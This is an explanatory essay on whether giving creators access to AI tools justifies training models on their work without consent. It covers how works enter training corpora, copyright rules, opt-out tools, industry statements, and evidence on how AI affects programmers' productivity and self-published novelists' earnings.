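# The reciprocity argument for AI training data: can access to AI tools repay creators, and does it answer the objection from consent?

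## How published work becomes training data

Generative AI models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and programs that produce images, music and code on request. Developers train each model on a training corpus, a very large collection of existing works such as books, news articles, blog posts, forum answers, photographs, songs and software. People made most of these works for other purposes, and AI companies asked or paid few of the creators before using them.

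One defence of this practice, the reciprocity argument, is that training is justified because the people who made the works can use the resulting tools like everyone else. Critics reply with the consent objection, that using a person's work without permission wrongs them even if they benefit. People on both sides often confuse whether creators get something in return with whether they gave permission. Judging either argument requires some knowledge of how a work gets into a model and who could have stopped it.

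### From publication to chatbot

A novelist might have one novel out with a commercial publisher and also keep a blog. The novel and the blog would reach an AI company by different routes.

Blog posts like these are collected by crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and save a copy of what they find. Some AI companies run their own crawlers. Many developers also start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web that anyone can download, so the developer's copy of a post is often made from one held by an organisation that trains no models. The novel is for sale and should not appear in a crawl unless somebody has pirated it. The clearest evidence of how a company acquires books comes from a lawsuit that authors brought against Anthropic, the maker of Claude. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use*, the company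 downloaded millions of books from pirate sites. It also bought printed copies, tore off the bindings and scanned every page, to build a library it meant to keep "forever". A publisher can also supply files under a licence.

Developers then discard most of the pages collected from the web. *CuraWeb* (2026), an English-language corpus drawn from Common Crawl snapshots of 2013 to 2024, started from 184.9 billion documents. Software extracted the main text of each page, leaving out headers, footers and advertising. Fingerprinting was then used to remove exact duplicates, which left 41.4 billion documents, and a blocklist of spam and adult sites reduced the total to 39.1 billion.

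At this stage, a post begins to lose its link to its author. If the novelist's name appears only in the banner of her blog, it is removed with the banner. A byline inside the text may survive. *CORTEX* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares its own pipeline with four well-known ones and reports that none of the four extracted page metadata such as the date of publication. If another site has reposted one of her essays word for word, the corpus may keep that site's copy instead of hers. Some pipelines also remove parts of a document. Gan and colleagues score every sentence with a small model and keep those above a threshold, so a post can enter the corpus with sentences missing. The developer may still have the page's web address, but it is not normally used in training.

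A document that passes the filters may still be left out of the training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, drew on a pool of 9.97 billion documents, and its final training mix held 3.87 billion. Web pages made up about three quarters of that mix. It contained a little over half the pool's volume of web pages, while computer code went in roughly three times over. The novelist could search an open corpus for her blog, but she cannot search a commercial model's training data because the companies do not disclose it, as *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) points out.

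A program then tokenises the text by splitting it into tokens, short runs of characters that average about three quarters of an English word, and replacing each with a number. A novel of 100,000 words becomes a string of about 133,000 numbers. The training data for *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a mid-sized model, came to 20.7 trillion tokens.

Training a model on a book involves making several copies of it. Mondaq's *District Court Finds That Using Copyrighted Works to Train Large Language Models* lists those the court described for each book Anthropic chose for training. Anthropic took a working copy from the library, made a cleaned copy without page numbers and the like, and then made a tokenised copy, which it copied repeatedly during training. The court also assumed, only for the purpose of the motion before it, that the finished model contained a "compressed" copy.

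During training, the model receives a stretch of tokens and predicts the next one. The training program compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right answer more likely. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) describes the result as a set of numerical parameters rather than accessible copies of individual works, although models sometimes memorise passages and reproduce them. OpenAI's *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) likens ChatGPT to a teacher who has learned from long study and does not store the materials in her head, though a teacher may also know a few poems by heart. Lawyers still dispute whether a model's weights amount to a copy. The weights carry no labels linking them to a particular author, and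 researchers have only partial methods for tracing an output back to the works behind it.

The company then builds the model into a chatbot, and the novelist can open an account like anyone else. Many chatbots also search the web while they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If she asks about a subject she has blogged on, the system may fetch her post and copy it again. This time the web address can come with it, so the answer can cite her.

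### Creators and rightsholders

A creator is anyone who made a work found in a training corpus, whether a novelist or someone who once answered a plumbing question on a forum. The rightsholder is whoever owns the copyright, often someone other than the creator.

The novelist's contract probably gives her publisher some or all of the rights in the novel. Wührl and colleagues treat such a transfer as typical of publishers, which they distinguish from platforms such as Medium or Reddit that host work and typically don't edit it. The novelist most likely still owns the text of her blog, though the host's terms of service may let the host use it in many ways. A programmer's code usually belongs to their employer. Ownership is more complicated in music. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) note in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* that a single track may involve several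 singers, a songwriter, a producer, sound engineers and a sample from another artist, and that rights can lapse or change hands. Some folk songs have no traceable author, and the communities that cherish them may not regard them as individual property.

An AI company can therefore hold a valid licence for a book whose author never agreed to its use. Wührl and colleagues report that creators see their publishers license work without their consent. Such deals also leave out most creators. Serena Dederding of the Copyright Licensing Agency, which sells licences on behalf of British authors and publishers, told a UK Parliament committee that direct deals tend to be between the larger AI developers and the larger publishing houses and news organisations. A publisher might negotiate a licence for the novel, but nobody is likely to do so for the blog.

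### What copyright covers

Copyright arises automatically when someone creates an original work, and it gives the owner control over copying and certain other acts. It protects the particular expression but does not protect ideas or facts, or usually style. Anyone who copies a substantial part without permission infringes copyright unless an exception applies.

Copyright exceptions differ by country. In the United States, fair use is a general defence that courts apply case by case, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Courts have begun to apply it to AI training. Other countries have exceptions for text and data mining, which let computers copy works in order to analyse them. According to the Communications and Digital Committee, Japan and Singapore allow commercial mining, the United Kingdom allows mining only for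 non-commercial research, and the European Union allows commercial mining of lawfully accessible works unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right. The British government once preferred a rule like the European one but no longer does, according to WiredGov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026).

### Permission and payment

Consent is permission that the person could have refused. A neighbour who asks to borrow a ladder, and would accept a refusal, is asking for consent. Compensation makes up for a loss or pays for a use, as when a driver pays to repair a car they dented or a tenant pays rent. Either can occur without the other. The ladder's owner consents without being compensated, and the car's owner may be paid for the full repair without ever having agreed to the dent.

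In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed drew a related distinction between two ways the law can protect what a person owns. Under a property rule, others may use or take the thing only with the owner's permission and at a price the owner accepts. In an ordinary house sale, for example, the owner can decline even an offer of double the market value. Under a liability rule, others may take the thing without permission if they pay compensation set by someone else. If the state needs the land under the house for a road, the owner cannot refuse, and a court or an official valuer sets the compensation.

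The choice of rule matters most to an owner who values her house above its market price, perhaps because her children grew up there. A property rule protects that extra value, but she loses it in a compulsory purchase at market price. Under a liability rule, however, one stubborn owner cannot block a road, and nobody has to strike hundreds of separate bargains before building starts. Avoiding separate bargains matters more with a corpus of several billion documents.

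Copyright in its basic form is a property rule because the owner may refuse a use or set a price for it. A mining exception that requires no payment removes both powers for the uses it covers, so it is neither a property rule nor a liability rule.

### Opt-in, opt-out and robots.txt

An opt-in system lets a developer use a work only after the rightsholder agrees, while an opt-out system lets the developer use it unless the rightsholder objects. The rightsholder can in principle refuse under either system, but Mark Nottingham, who has long worked on internet standards, calls the move from opt-in to opt-out "a significant practical shift in power" in Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* (2025), because the rightsholder now has to act to keep a right that used to be the default.

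Website operators usually opt out through robots.txt, a text file that lists the parts of a site crawlers may visit. The convention dates from 1994, and compliance is voluntary. According to Brookings, it worked for three decades because sites admitted search engines' crawlers in exchange for the readers the search engines sent back. In 2023 OpenAI began taking account of robots.txt instructions about AI training.

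The file does little for the novelist. If a platform hosts her blog, she may not be able to edit the file. It governs only one website, so it cannot cover a chapter that a fan has posted elsewhere or a scanned paperback. It also does not undo past training. OpenAI told the British government in its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) that nobody can currently make a model "forget" the patterns it has learned from a piece of data, and that objections should therefore apply only to future models.

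Some crawlers ignore the file. Hutiri and colleagues cite measurements in which crawlers complied less as the instructions became more restrictive. They also cite researchers who found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large dataset of images and captions.

A change at Google in 2026 gives some idea of how many sites refuse when refusing doesn't reduce their search traffic. Until then, a site could keep its content out of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on Google's results pages, only by giving up search traffic. After a British competition order, Google added a separate setting, open to every site by 31 August. Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, found that AI Overviews still cited more than 99.5 percent of sites at the end of the first week, and that the uncited share had not risen by mid-November. Operators who block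 AI crawlers have already objected to one use of their text, but even their sites did not withdraw in measurable numbers.

That could mean operators want the exposure, or that they have not heard of the setting or have not got round to using it. Eleven weeks of citation rates cannot separate these explanations. AI Overviews also link to the pages they draw on, so an operator might accept them and still object to training.

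### Media Manager

In May 2024 OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would apply opt-outs to individual works instead of websites. The company conceded that many creators do not control the sites where their work appears. Creators and owners would tell the company what they owned and whether OpenAI could train on it, and software would recognise those works across many sources. OpenAI aimed to have the tool in place "by 2025".

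Complaints began at once. *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works* (Goldman, 2024) reported one musician's objection that the offer did not address the copying OpenAI had already done. Ed Newton-Rex, who founded Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies models trained with permission, thought the burden fell on the wrong party. *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (PetaPixel, 2025) quotes him as saying, "Most creators will never even hear about it, let alone use it."

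OpenAI did not release Media Manager by the deadline. PetaPixel reported that the company had last commented publicly on the tool in August 2024, when a spokesperson said it was still in development. In February 2025 OpenAI argued that the United Kingdom should adopt a broad exception rather than an opt-out regime, partly because, it said, no machine-readable standard yet worked at scale for individual works. Media Manager was supposed to fill roughly that gap. According to The Decoder's *Paying artists for AI art would be 'cool'*, the tool was still missing when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed paying artists in a TED interview that spring. As of December 2026 OpenAI appears not to have launched it or announced that it has dropped the plan.

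## The reciprocity argument and its versions

The novelist has no reliable way to take her blog out of the training data, but she can open an account and use a chatbot that her posts may have helped to train. People who defend the reciprocity argument think this goes a long way towards settling what the company owes her. They rarely spell out every step:

1. Developers use creators' works to train AI models.
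2. The resulting tools benefit those creators as well as other people.
3. The benefit is an adequate return for the use of the works.
4. If creators receive an adequate return for a use of their works, the use is permissible even though nobody asked them.

If all four are true, developers may train on creators' works without asking.

The first two premises are factual claims. Few people dispute the first in general, although a creator usually can't confirm it for her own work. The second is less clear. A translator might save an hour a day with a chatbot but lose half her clients to it, so she benefits in one sense and is worse off overall. Whether the second premise is true also depends on whether "those creators" means each of them, most of them or creators as a group.

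Premise 3 is about fairness, and it depends on how we measure what is adequate. The measure could be how much the work improved the model, how much the creator lost through its use, or what she would have charged. These measures can give very different results. A single blog post probably improves a model very little, yet its author might have refused to sell it for training at any price.

Premise 4 concerns rights. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, it puts creative work under a liability rule. The developer chooses the compensation and also judges that it is enough, whereas in a compulsory purchase a court or a valuer sets it. Someone who thinks a property rule should protect creative work will reject premise 4, even if they accept the other three. Similarly, you could object to a stranger taking your car overnight even if they returned it washed, with a full tank, and you were better off.

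*Dream machine* (2026), an account of AI and the creative economy, reports that the simplest and most universal objection creators raised was that training is a use that requires their consent. It separately lists a demand for credit and, where appropriate, compensation. A company that fully met this demand could still face the objection that it had not obtained consent.

None of the premises is about the law. Whether the creator can use the product is not one of the factors American courts weigh when they decide fair use, so a developer confident of winning on fair use doesn't legally need the reciprocity argument. People who speak for the industry often move between the two arguments.

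### Benefits that outweigh the complaint

Scott Farquhar, a co-founder of the software company Atlassian and chair of the Tech Council of Australia, gave a blunt version of the argument on ABC television in August 2025. The interviewer, Sarah Ferguson, told him that artists call the use of their work theft and asked whether it should stop. According to Startup Daily's *Tech Council boss Scott Farquhar says it's cool to lift Atlassian's IP* (2025), he replied that the benefits of large language models "outweigh" those issues.

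This reasoning does not require premises 2 and 3. An illustrator who never uses a chatbot could lose her livelihood, and the gains to everybody else might still exceed her loss. Farquhar instead needs to show that the total benefit is large enough, and to explain why a gain to some people permits a wrong to others. He also needs to show that developers could not have produced most of the same benefits while asking creators for permission or paying them.

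US President Donald Trump offered a reason of that last kind in a July 2025 speech. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes him as saying that AI must be able to use the pool of human knowledge without thousands of contract negotiations, and reports his fear that China would otherwise gain an insurmountable lead. If he is right about the negotiations, they are a good reason not to bargain with each creator. They are a weaker reason to pay nothing, since a liability rule, which requires payment but not permission, also avoids separate bargains.

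Ferguson then asked Farquhar whether he would have minded a newcomer using Atlassian's intellectual property without paying. Farquhar said it would have been fair if the use was "transformative", a term from American fair use law for a use that makes something new. He would have objected to someone using it "to compete with me", but not to someone using all the world's software to help people write better software. By this point he was relying on fair use, with an exception for competing uses.

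That condition is awkward for him, because competition is much of what artists complain about. The Guardian's *Scott Farquhar thinks Australia should let AI train for free on creative content* (2025) argued that his case would hold if every use were guaranteed to be transformative and not to harm creators' markets. It cited a report by the US Copyright Office, which warned that AI output can dilute the market for a kind of work even when it doesn't resemble any particular example. Farquhar might answer that he meant only direct competition, but that distinction may not matter much to a composer of advertising jingles who loses clients to a music generator.

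The Australian government did not follow his advice. It decided that technology companies should pay for the copyrighted material they train on, according to the presenter in *ABC Radio Interview*, an interview with the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland. In 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, insisted in a clip played in Rowland's *Radio interview* that artists should have control, including control of "the price and value of their work". This goes further than a duty to pay, which is compatible with a liability rule, because giving artists control of the price amounts to a property rule.

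### Access as payment

A defender could instead claim that each creator is paid with access to a useful tool. Payment in kind is common. A farmhand, for example, may receive board and lodging as part of their wages. For access to count as payment in the same way, it has to reach the people whose works went into the model, be worth enough to each of them, and be given in exchange for the work. The last condition is hard to meet because people who have never published anything can get the same access on the same terms.

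OpenAI came close to this version in its May 2024 statement on data, though it did not claim that access to ChatGPT compensates creators for the use of their works. The company wrote that its mission to benefit humanity covered creators and publishers as well as users, and that it wanted to help develop "a broadly beneficial social contract for content in the AI age". In the same sentence, it said it believed that learning from content is fair use. If so, OpenAI needs no permission and owes no return, so any social contract would be voluntary.

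OpenAI was more definite about money. It said it was exploring "new economic models" with creators and publishers, and that it pays partners for non-public material such as archives. It does not seek paid partnerships for "purely publicly available information". The novelist's publisher may therefore have non-public material to sell, but she gets only the use of the chatbot in return for her public blog.

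Sam Altman made a similar argument in his TED interview of April 2025. The interviewer, Chris Anderson, showed a picture of Charlie Brown that he had generated with OpenAI's software, and said that at first glance it looked like theft. According to the transcript published by The Singju Post, Altman answered that OpenAI wanted to build tools that would let people make better art and write better novels. He said that when creators have had more powerful technology, "we collectively get better creative output". That may well be true, but a particular novelist could still sell fewer books even if readers get more and better novels.

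Altman then said it would be good to explore a revenue-sharing model in which artists opt in to letting users request work in their name, and earn money when users do. Artists would give permission and be paid, but only for the use of their names in prompts. The model would do nothing for people whose forum answers helped train the AI but whom no user will ever name. Altman doubted that anyone could trace influence more finely, since a musician could hardly say how much of a new song came from one heard at age 11.

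### A share for everyone

Altman has also suggested handing out computing power, which is closer to money than a chatbot account is. On a podcast in May 2024, he wondered whether "universal basic compute" might replace universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everybody. TechSpot reported that each person would get a share of the computing power of GPT-7, then a hypothetical future model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. In the same interview, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*, he called making AI tools free or cheap a very important part of OpenAI's mission. He returned to the idea of a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*.

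A painter who doesn't want to use AI could still benefit from a share that people can sell, so it avoids one problem with payment in kind. But Altman was discussing AI's effect on jobs on the podcast, and the balance of power between capital and labour in the essay. He did not present the share as payment for training data.

Altman's proposals have since shifted from computing power towards ownership. In spring 2026 he favoured "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities", according to Weeks, a newsletter writer critical of the plan. The policy paper that OpenAI released that April recommends a public wealth fund for "every citizen", as quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. The Decoder reports that the paper ranks access to AI with literacy and electricity. OpenAI calls these ideas exploratory in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence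 Age* (2026), the web page that introduces them. By July Altman had reportedly suggested that leading AI companies give 5 percent of their equity to a US public fund, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026).

Anthropic has made comparable offers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that taxes on "relevant companies" could finance a basic income (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic later committed some of its shares to a public benefit fund.

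One could defend an equal payment to everyone as a rough way of repaying creators. Axios points out that anybody who has posted a comment, a review or a holiday photograph may have contributed to the training data, and nobody is going to trace each contribution. But the payments would not closely match the contributions. A fund for American citizens would pay citizens who have never been online and exclude a blogger in Nairobi whose posts are in the training data. Creators would also have to wait, since Axios describes the thinking of Amodei and others as spreading the wealth later, if AI creates trillions of dollars of it, instead of paying people now.

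Treating AI access as a public entitlement also raises the question of who pays for it. According to Tech Policy Press, OpenAI's paper asks governments to think of access as they once thought of electricity and the internet, and even to subsidise it. Since creators pay taxes, they would help fund a subsidy for the access that is supposed to repay them.

### A debt owed by users

A defender who appeals to the fair play principle argues that the novelist is the one who owes something. Suppose the households on a private lane take turns clearing the snow. A family that drives down the lane every morning but never shovels takes advantage of its neighbours. Similarly, the argument goes, a chatbot works only because it was trained on the writing of a vast number of people, so a writer who uses it while withholding her own work is a free rider.

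If this argument worked, it would explain why a creator ought not to refuse, which neither a large total benefit nor a free account explains by itself. But training would have to count as a cooperative scheme and not simply a company's business. The novelist would have to have accepted the benefit, which is doubtful if all she has done is see an AI summary above her search results. Her work would also have to be a reasonable share of the burden, and she might say that she already pays her share through a monthly subscription.

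The timing is also a problem, because developers collected most of the works for the first chatbots before anyone could benefit from one. A duty that arises from using the tools also cannot apply to a painter who avoids them. OpenAI's 2024 statement does not go so far as to say that creators owe the company their work.

### Creators who would have agreed

Some creators are pleased that AI developers used their work. In January 2026, Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis, wrote on his blog, antirez, about the code that AI models had been trained on: "I feel great to be part of that." He saw the models as a continuation of his life's work of "democratizing code, systems, knowledge", and expected them to help small teams compete with large companies, as open source software did in the 1990s. He was less happy that a few companies might control the technology, and he worried about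 programmers losing their jobs.

Willison (2026), in *Don't fall into the anti-AI hype*, praised this passage's hopeful outlook and noted that the post had set off heated discussions on two programmers' forums that day. Sanfilippo was speaking after the fact about his own code, and he had long shared code for others to use, so his attitude is poor evidence of what a photographer who makes a living selling licences would have said.

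The writer Kevin Kelly is even more enthusiastic about AI training on his work. In The Technium's *Paying AIs to Read My Books*, he reports finding four of his books in the pirated library that led authors to sue Anthropic, and feeling "honored" to be among books that could train the AIs he uses every day. He predicts that authors will soon pay companies to include their books, because people will rely on AI to find things and a book missing from the training data will be practically unknown. According to The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, the economist Tyler Cowen now writes partly for AI, to increase his influence and teach the models about things he cares about. Both men want their ideas to spread, which is a different benefit from access to AI tools. It probably appeals more to essayists than to people who sell stock photographs.

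A defender who relies on hypothetical consent has to show that creators in general would have agreed to the terms they actually got, and that an agreement nobody made can count as a justification. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) reports interviews with creative workers, all of whom wanted compensation for AI training on their work. Some did not want credit, because they could not control what users might make from their work and did not want to be associated with it. For personal projects, as opposed to work done for an employer, payment might not fully remove the feeling that the use was unethical. Interviews cannot show how common these views are. They suggest that some creators would have agreed to paid use, which is no evidence that they would have agreed to unpaid use.

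In June 2024, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, made a claim that sounds similar but is about what people did, not what they would have done. He said that under a social contract dating from the 1990s anyone could copy content on the open web, and that such content "has been freeware", SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. Search Engine Land's *Microsoft AI CEO* adds that he made an exception for websites that explicitly opt out. This is an appeal to tacit consent, though Suleyman also mentioned fair use. If the argument holds, it holds even if creators gain nothing from AI. A month earlier, OpenAI had used "social contract" for an arrangement it still hoped to develop.

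### A shared stock of culture

One version of the reciprocity argument holds that AI developers and the people who use their tools draw on earlier work and add something for those who come after, as artists always have. A novelist, for example, learns to write dialogue by reading other people's novels and pays their authors no royalty for what she learned. On this view, the return goes to the culture as a whole, and no particular creator can demand a share of it.

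In 2023, the journalist Kevin Roose suggested to Altman that OpenAI should have asked for permission. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sam Altman defends training AI to learn from copyrighted works*, Altman replied that AI should be allowed to "read the internet and learn" as humans do. He also said he hoped to share revenue with artists and that many of them want their work included.

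A fuller statement comes from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, Perault (2026) argues that anyone who can lawfully reach information may read, analyse and build on it, with or without a machine. A book publisher cannot forbid people to summarise a book or resell their copy. Search engines could never have negotiated with every website before copying its pages, and the copying brought publishers readers. Perault expects AI to bring publishers a comparable return, because a work in a training corpus is easier to discover through AI, though he concedes that many publishers fear their share will be too small.

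Perault limits his argument to lawful access, which means public web pages, purchased copies and material obtained under contract. It does not cover getting round a paywall or downloading pirated books. He would let publishers, including the novelist with her blog, state their preferences in a machine-readable form, but developers could choose whether to respect them, and a website's terms of service could not override fair use. He also thinks that platforms should not opt their users out by default. He supports licences for private data and for outputs that would otherwise infringe copyright, but relies on fair use for ordinary training on public pages.

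A defender of this version has to show that training resembles human borrowing in the respects that matter. When Farquhar compared AI to artists who take inspiration from their predecessors, Ferguson replied that those artists had at least bought the album. Scale is another difference, because one well-read novelist adds one competitor to the market, whereas a model trained on the same books can serve millions of users at once. The defender also has to show that developers put something back into the shared stock, but the leading companies don't release the weights of their best models.

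### What developers owe the commons

Creative Commons, the non-profit that publishes standard licences for sharing creative work, uses the word reciprocity for almost the opposite demand. In an April 2025 post, it complained that companies building commercial models take from the commons, the pool of knowledge that people share freely, without giving enough back. Volunteers who write encyclopedia articles don't do it for money or fame, but some lose the will to contribute when companies use their work without credit and crawlers drive up the cost of running the sites.

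The post proposes a remedy close to the fair play principle and places the duty on the developer. It says that those who benefit from the commons and can give back should do so, for example by crediting sources, supporting open infrastructure, building datasets cooperatively, letting data holders signal their preferences about training, or releasing model weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a model whose weights are public, and its developer cannot later withdraw it or raise the price, whereas a company can do both with a chatbot.

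Creative Commons does not want "a mandatory 1:1 exchange" between each person and the commons, and defenders of the reciprocity argument also do not want companies to have to repay every creator individually. The two sides disagree about whether a company has given enough back once it offers the public a product.

The think tank Open Future has worked out what such a duty might look like for museums, libraries and archives. In its *Beyond Control and Compensation* (2026), Paul Keller proposes that these institutions keep their online collections open to everyone but charge large companies for bulk downloads and high-speed connections. Researchers, non-profits and open source projects would get the same service free or on easy terms. His model is Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid service that supplies Wikipedia's content in bulk. He says companies use it because it is more efficient than scraping.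 Critics had objected that conditions on access would shut out small developers, and Keller responds that charges should depend on an organisation's size and resources. The money would pay for digitising and looking after the collections, and none would go to the people who wrote the letters or took the photographs in them.

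## What creators gain and lose from AI tools

The second premise of the reciprocity argument is that AI tools benefit the people whose work was used to train them. Whether a creator benefits depends on how much the tools help her and how demand for her work changes when clients and rivals have the same tools. Researchers usually measure these separately. Experiments and user surveys mostly measure the help, while sales figures, job adverts and surveys by professional bodies measure the changes in demand.

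### Faster programming

Some of the most careful experiments concern programmers, whose public code is part of many training corpora. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran one between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they already knew well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). For each task, a random draw decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use it. They had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

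That trial's measurement of speed is now out of date because the tools have improved a great deal. But the developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant, because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18 percent for the ten developers who had been in the first trial, and by 4 percent for the newcomers. The margin of error on each figure includes zero. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks with the most to gain. Some developers would not take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it.

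Newer estimates are higher but come from weaker methods. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded, and three times as fast. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an elaborate dashboard for their data. METR suspects the answers are too high. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates.

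In July, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, based on the company's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

When AI tools save one programmer time, they can also create extra work for another. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output.

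A salaried programmer may not keep much of the benefit, because if she finishes a task in half the time, her employer can give her another one. A freelancer who charges a fixed price keeps the time she saves, but her clients may ask for a lower price once they learn how long the work now takes.

### What people would need to be paid to give up AI

Economists have also tried to put a money value on access to AI. One measure is consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. Most people pay little or nothing for chatbots, so revenue is a poor guide to what the tools are worth to them.

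Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed 1,908 American users in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for one month for an amount drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. From the answers, they fitted a curve showing how the share of users who accept rises with the offer. The median is the offer that half the users would accept. For the mean, they averaged over the whole curve and counted anyone who would want more than $500 as wanting $500.

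The median was about $11 a month and the mean was $124.50. Multiplying the mean by 12 months and 115 million adult users gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year in the United States, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the estimate, puts it at $183 billion for July 2026. The increase since March came from new users, while the average value per user fell slightly. Two of the same economists had earlier estimated $97 billion for 2024, a figure quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

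A minority of users account for most of these large totals. Half of all users would accept the price of a cheap lunch to give up AI for a month, while 12 percent refused even $500.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not single out creators in their survey. They found that people who used AI for technical help, such as coding, valued it more than otherwise similar users did, but they found no significant difference for people who used it for writing or multimedia. This is weak evidence about professional writers and artists, because more than half the sample used AI for some sort of writing. METR asked its technical workers a similar question, and the typical respondent said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR doesn't put much weight on this figure, partly because it used an AI model to estimate the salaries.

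People may answer a survey differently from how they would act if real money were involved. More importantly for creators, Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not subtract the losses of people who compete with AI. An illustrator who would want $50 to give up her chatbot adds $50 to the monthly total, even if AI has cost her $500 in commissions.

### How a useful tool can lower its users' pay

A tool that speeds up a writer's work also speeds up her competitors' work. Suppose that ten copywriters each write 20 product descriptions a week and sell them for £50 each. A chatbot then lets anyone who uses it write twice as many in the same hours. If all ten use it, they have to accept a lower price, say £20, to sell 400 descriptions a week instead of 200. For simplicity, assume that no single writer can affect the price.

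| Who uses the chatbot | Descriptions sold | Price | Weekly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 each | £50 | £1,000 each |
| One writer only | 40 by that writer | £50 | £2,000 for that writer |
| All ten writers | 40 each | £20 | £800 each |
| All but one | 20 by the writer who refuses | £20 | £400 for that writer |

A researcher who timed the writers would correctly find that the chatbot had doubled their output, but with all ten using it, each earns £200 a week less than before. Together the writers lose £2,000 a week, while their clients save £6,000, or £30 on each of the 200 descriptions they would have bought anyway. If there are ten clients, the 20 people are on average at least £200 a week better off, even though all ten writers are worse off.

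Surveys of consumer surplus would not measure this loss. A writer whose weekly income would now fall from £800 to £400 without the chatbot would want about £400 a week to give it up. The survey would record that as a £400 benefit, even though she earned more than £800 before chatbots existed. It measures what she would lose by being without AI while everyone else has it, but whether AI has been good for her depends on how she would fare if nobody had it.

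Pay does not have to fall. If clients bought all 400 descriptions at £30, each writer would earn £1,200, and at £25 each would earn the same as before. Pay depends on how much more work clients want when it gets cheaper, and on how many of them stop hiring writers and use the chatbot themselves. Creators also buy from one another. A self-published novelist may lose some sales to AI-written novels but pay less for cover art and translation.

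The example is also a problem for defenders who stress that everyone gets the same access. A chatbot that only one writer can use doubles her income. Once all ten writers have it, customers benefit, but the income of all ten falls because universal access pushes down the price of their work.

### Novels

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a random sample of 14,419 genre novels, such as romances and thrillers, self-published on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. A large publisher supplied daily sales figures up to June 2026. The researchers ran the full text of every book through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, and classed a book as having substantial AI text if Pangram flagged more than a quarter of it.

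These books made up 20 percent of the sample but earned 11 percent of the revenue in the first 90 days after publication. Their share of all sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent by the second quarter of 2026.

Some authors have earned a lot from books with substantial AI text. Under the most successful author name, eight such books brought in $1.7 million within a year, before Amazon's cut. Most of the 824 author names that the researchers followed did not publish more often after their first such book, but 287 of the 385 that released more of them increased their monthly output.

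Authors who didn't use AI seem to have earned less per book. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared what books released in 2023 and in 2025 earned around their launch. For books with no detected AI text, average revenue fell in seven of the eight genres. Because these averages leave out books with detected AI text, the drop can't be just the result of averaging in AI books that sold badly.

The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where AI writing arrived last and in the smallest amount. Revenue per book there rose by 35 percent among books without AI text. The researchers regard this as a sign that AI, rather than a general slump, caused the fall elsewhere. But readers' tastes may have moved towards fantasy for unrelated reasons, and revenue per book had risen in 2024 before it fell. The researchers describe their comparisons only as associations.

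They also found that the number of books selling in a quarter grew about 19-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while revenue grew about ninefold. Launch revenue is a better guide than either figure, because the sample includes only books published since January 2023. The sample therefore began almost empty and was bound to fill up as older titles went on selling a few copies.

Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that readers may be better off with more novels to choose from at lower prices. They studied only self-published fiction, so their results may not apply to novelists with commercial publishers, whose books reach shops and reviewers by other routes.

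### Illustrators and photographers

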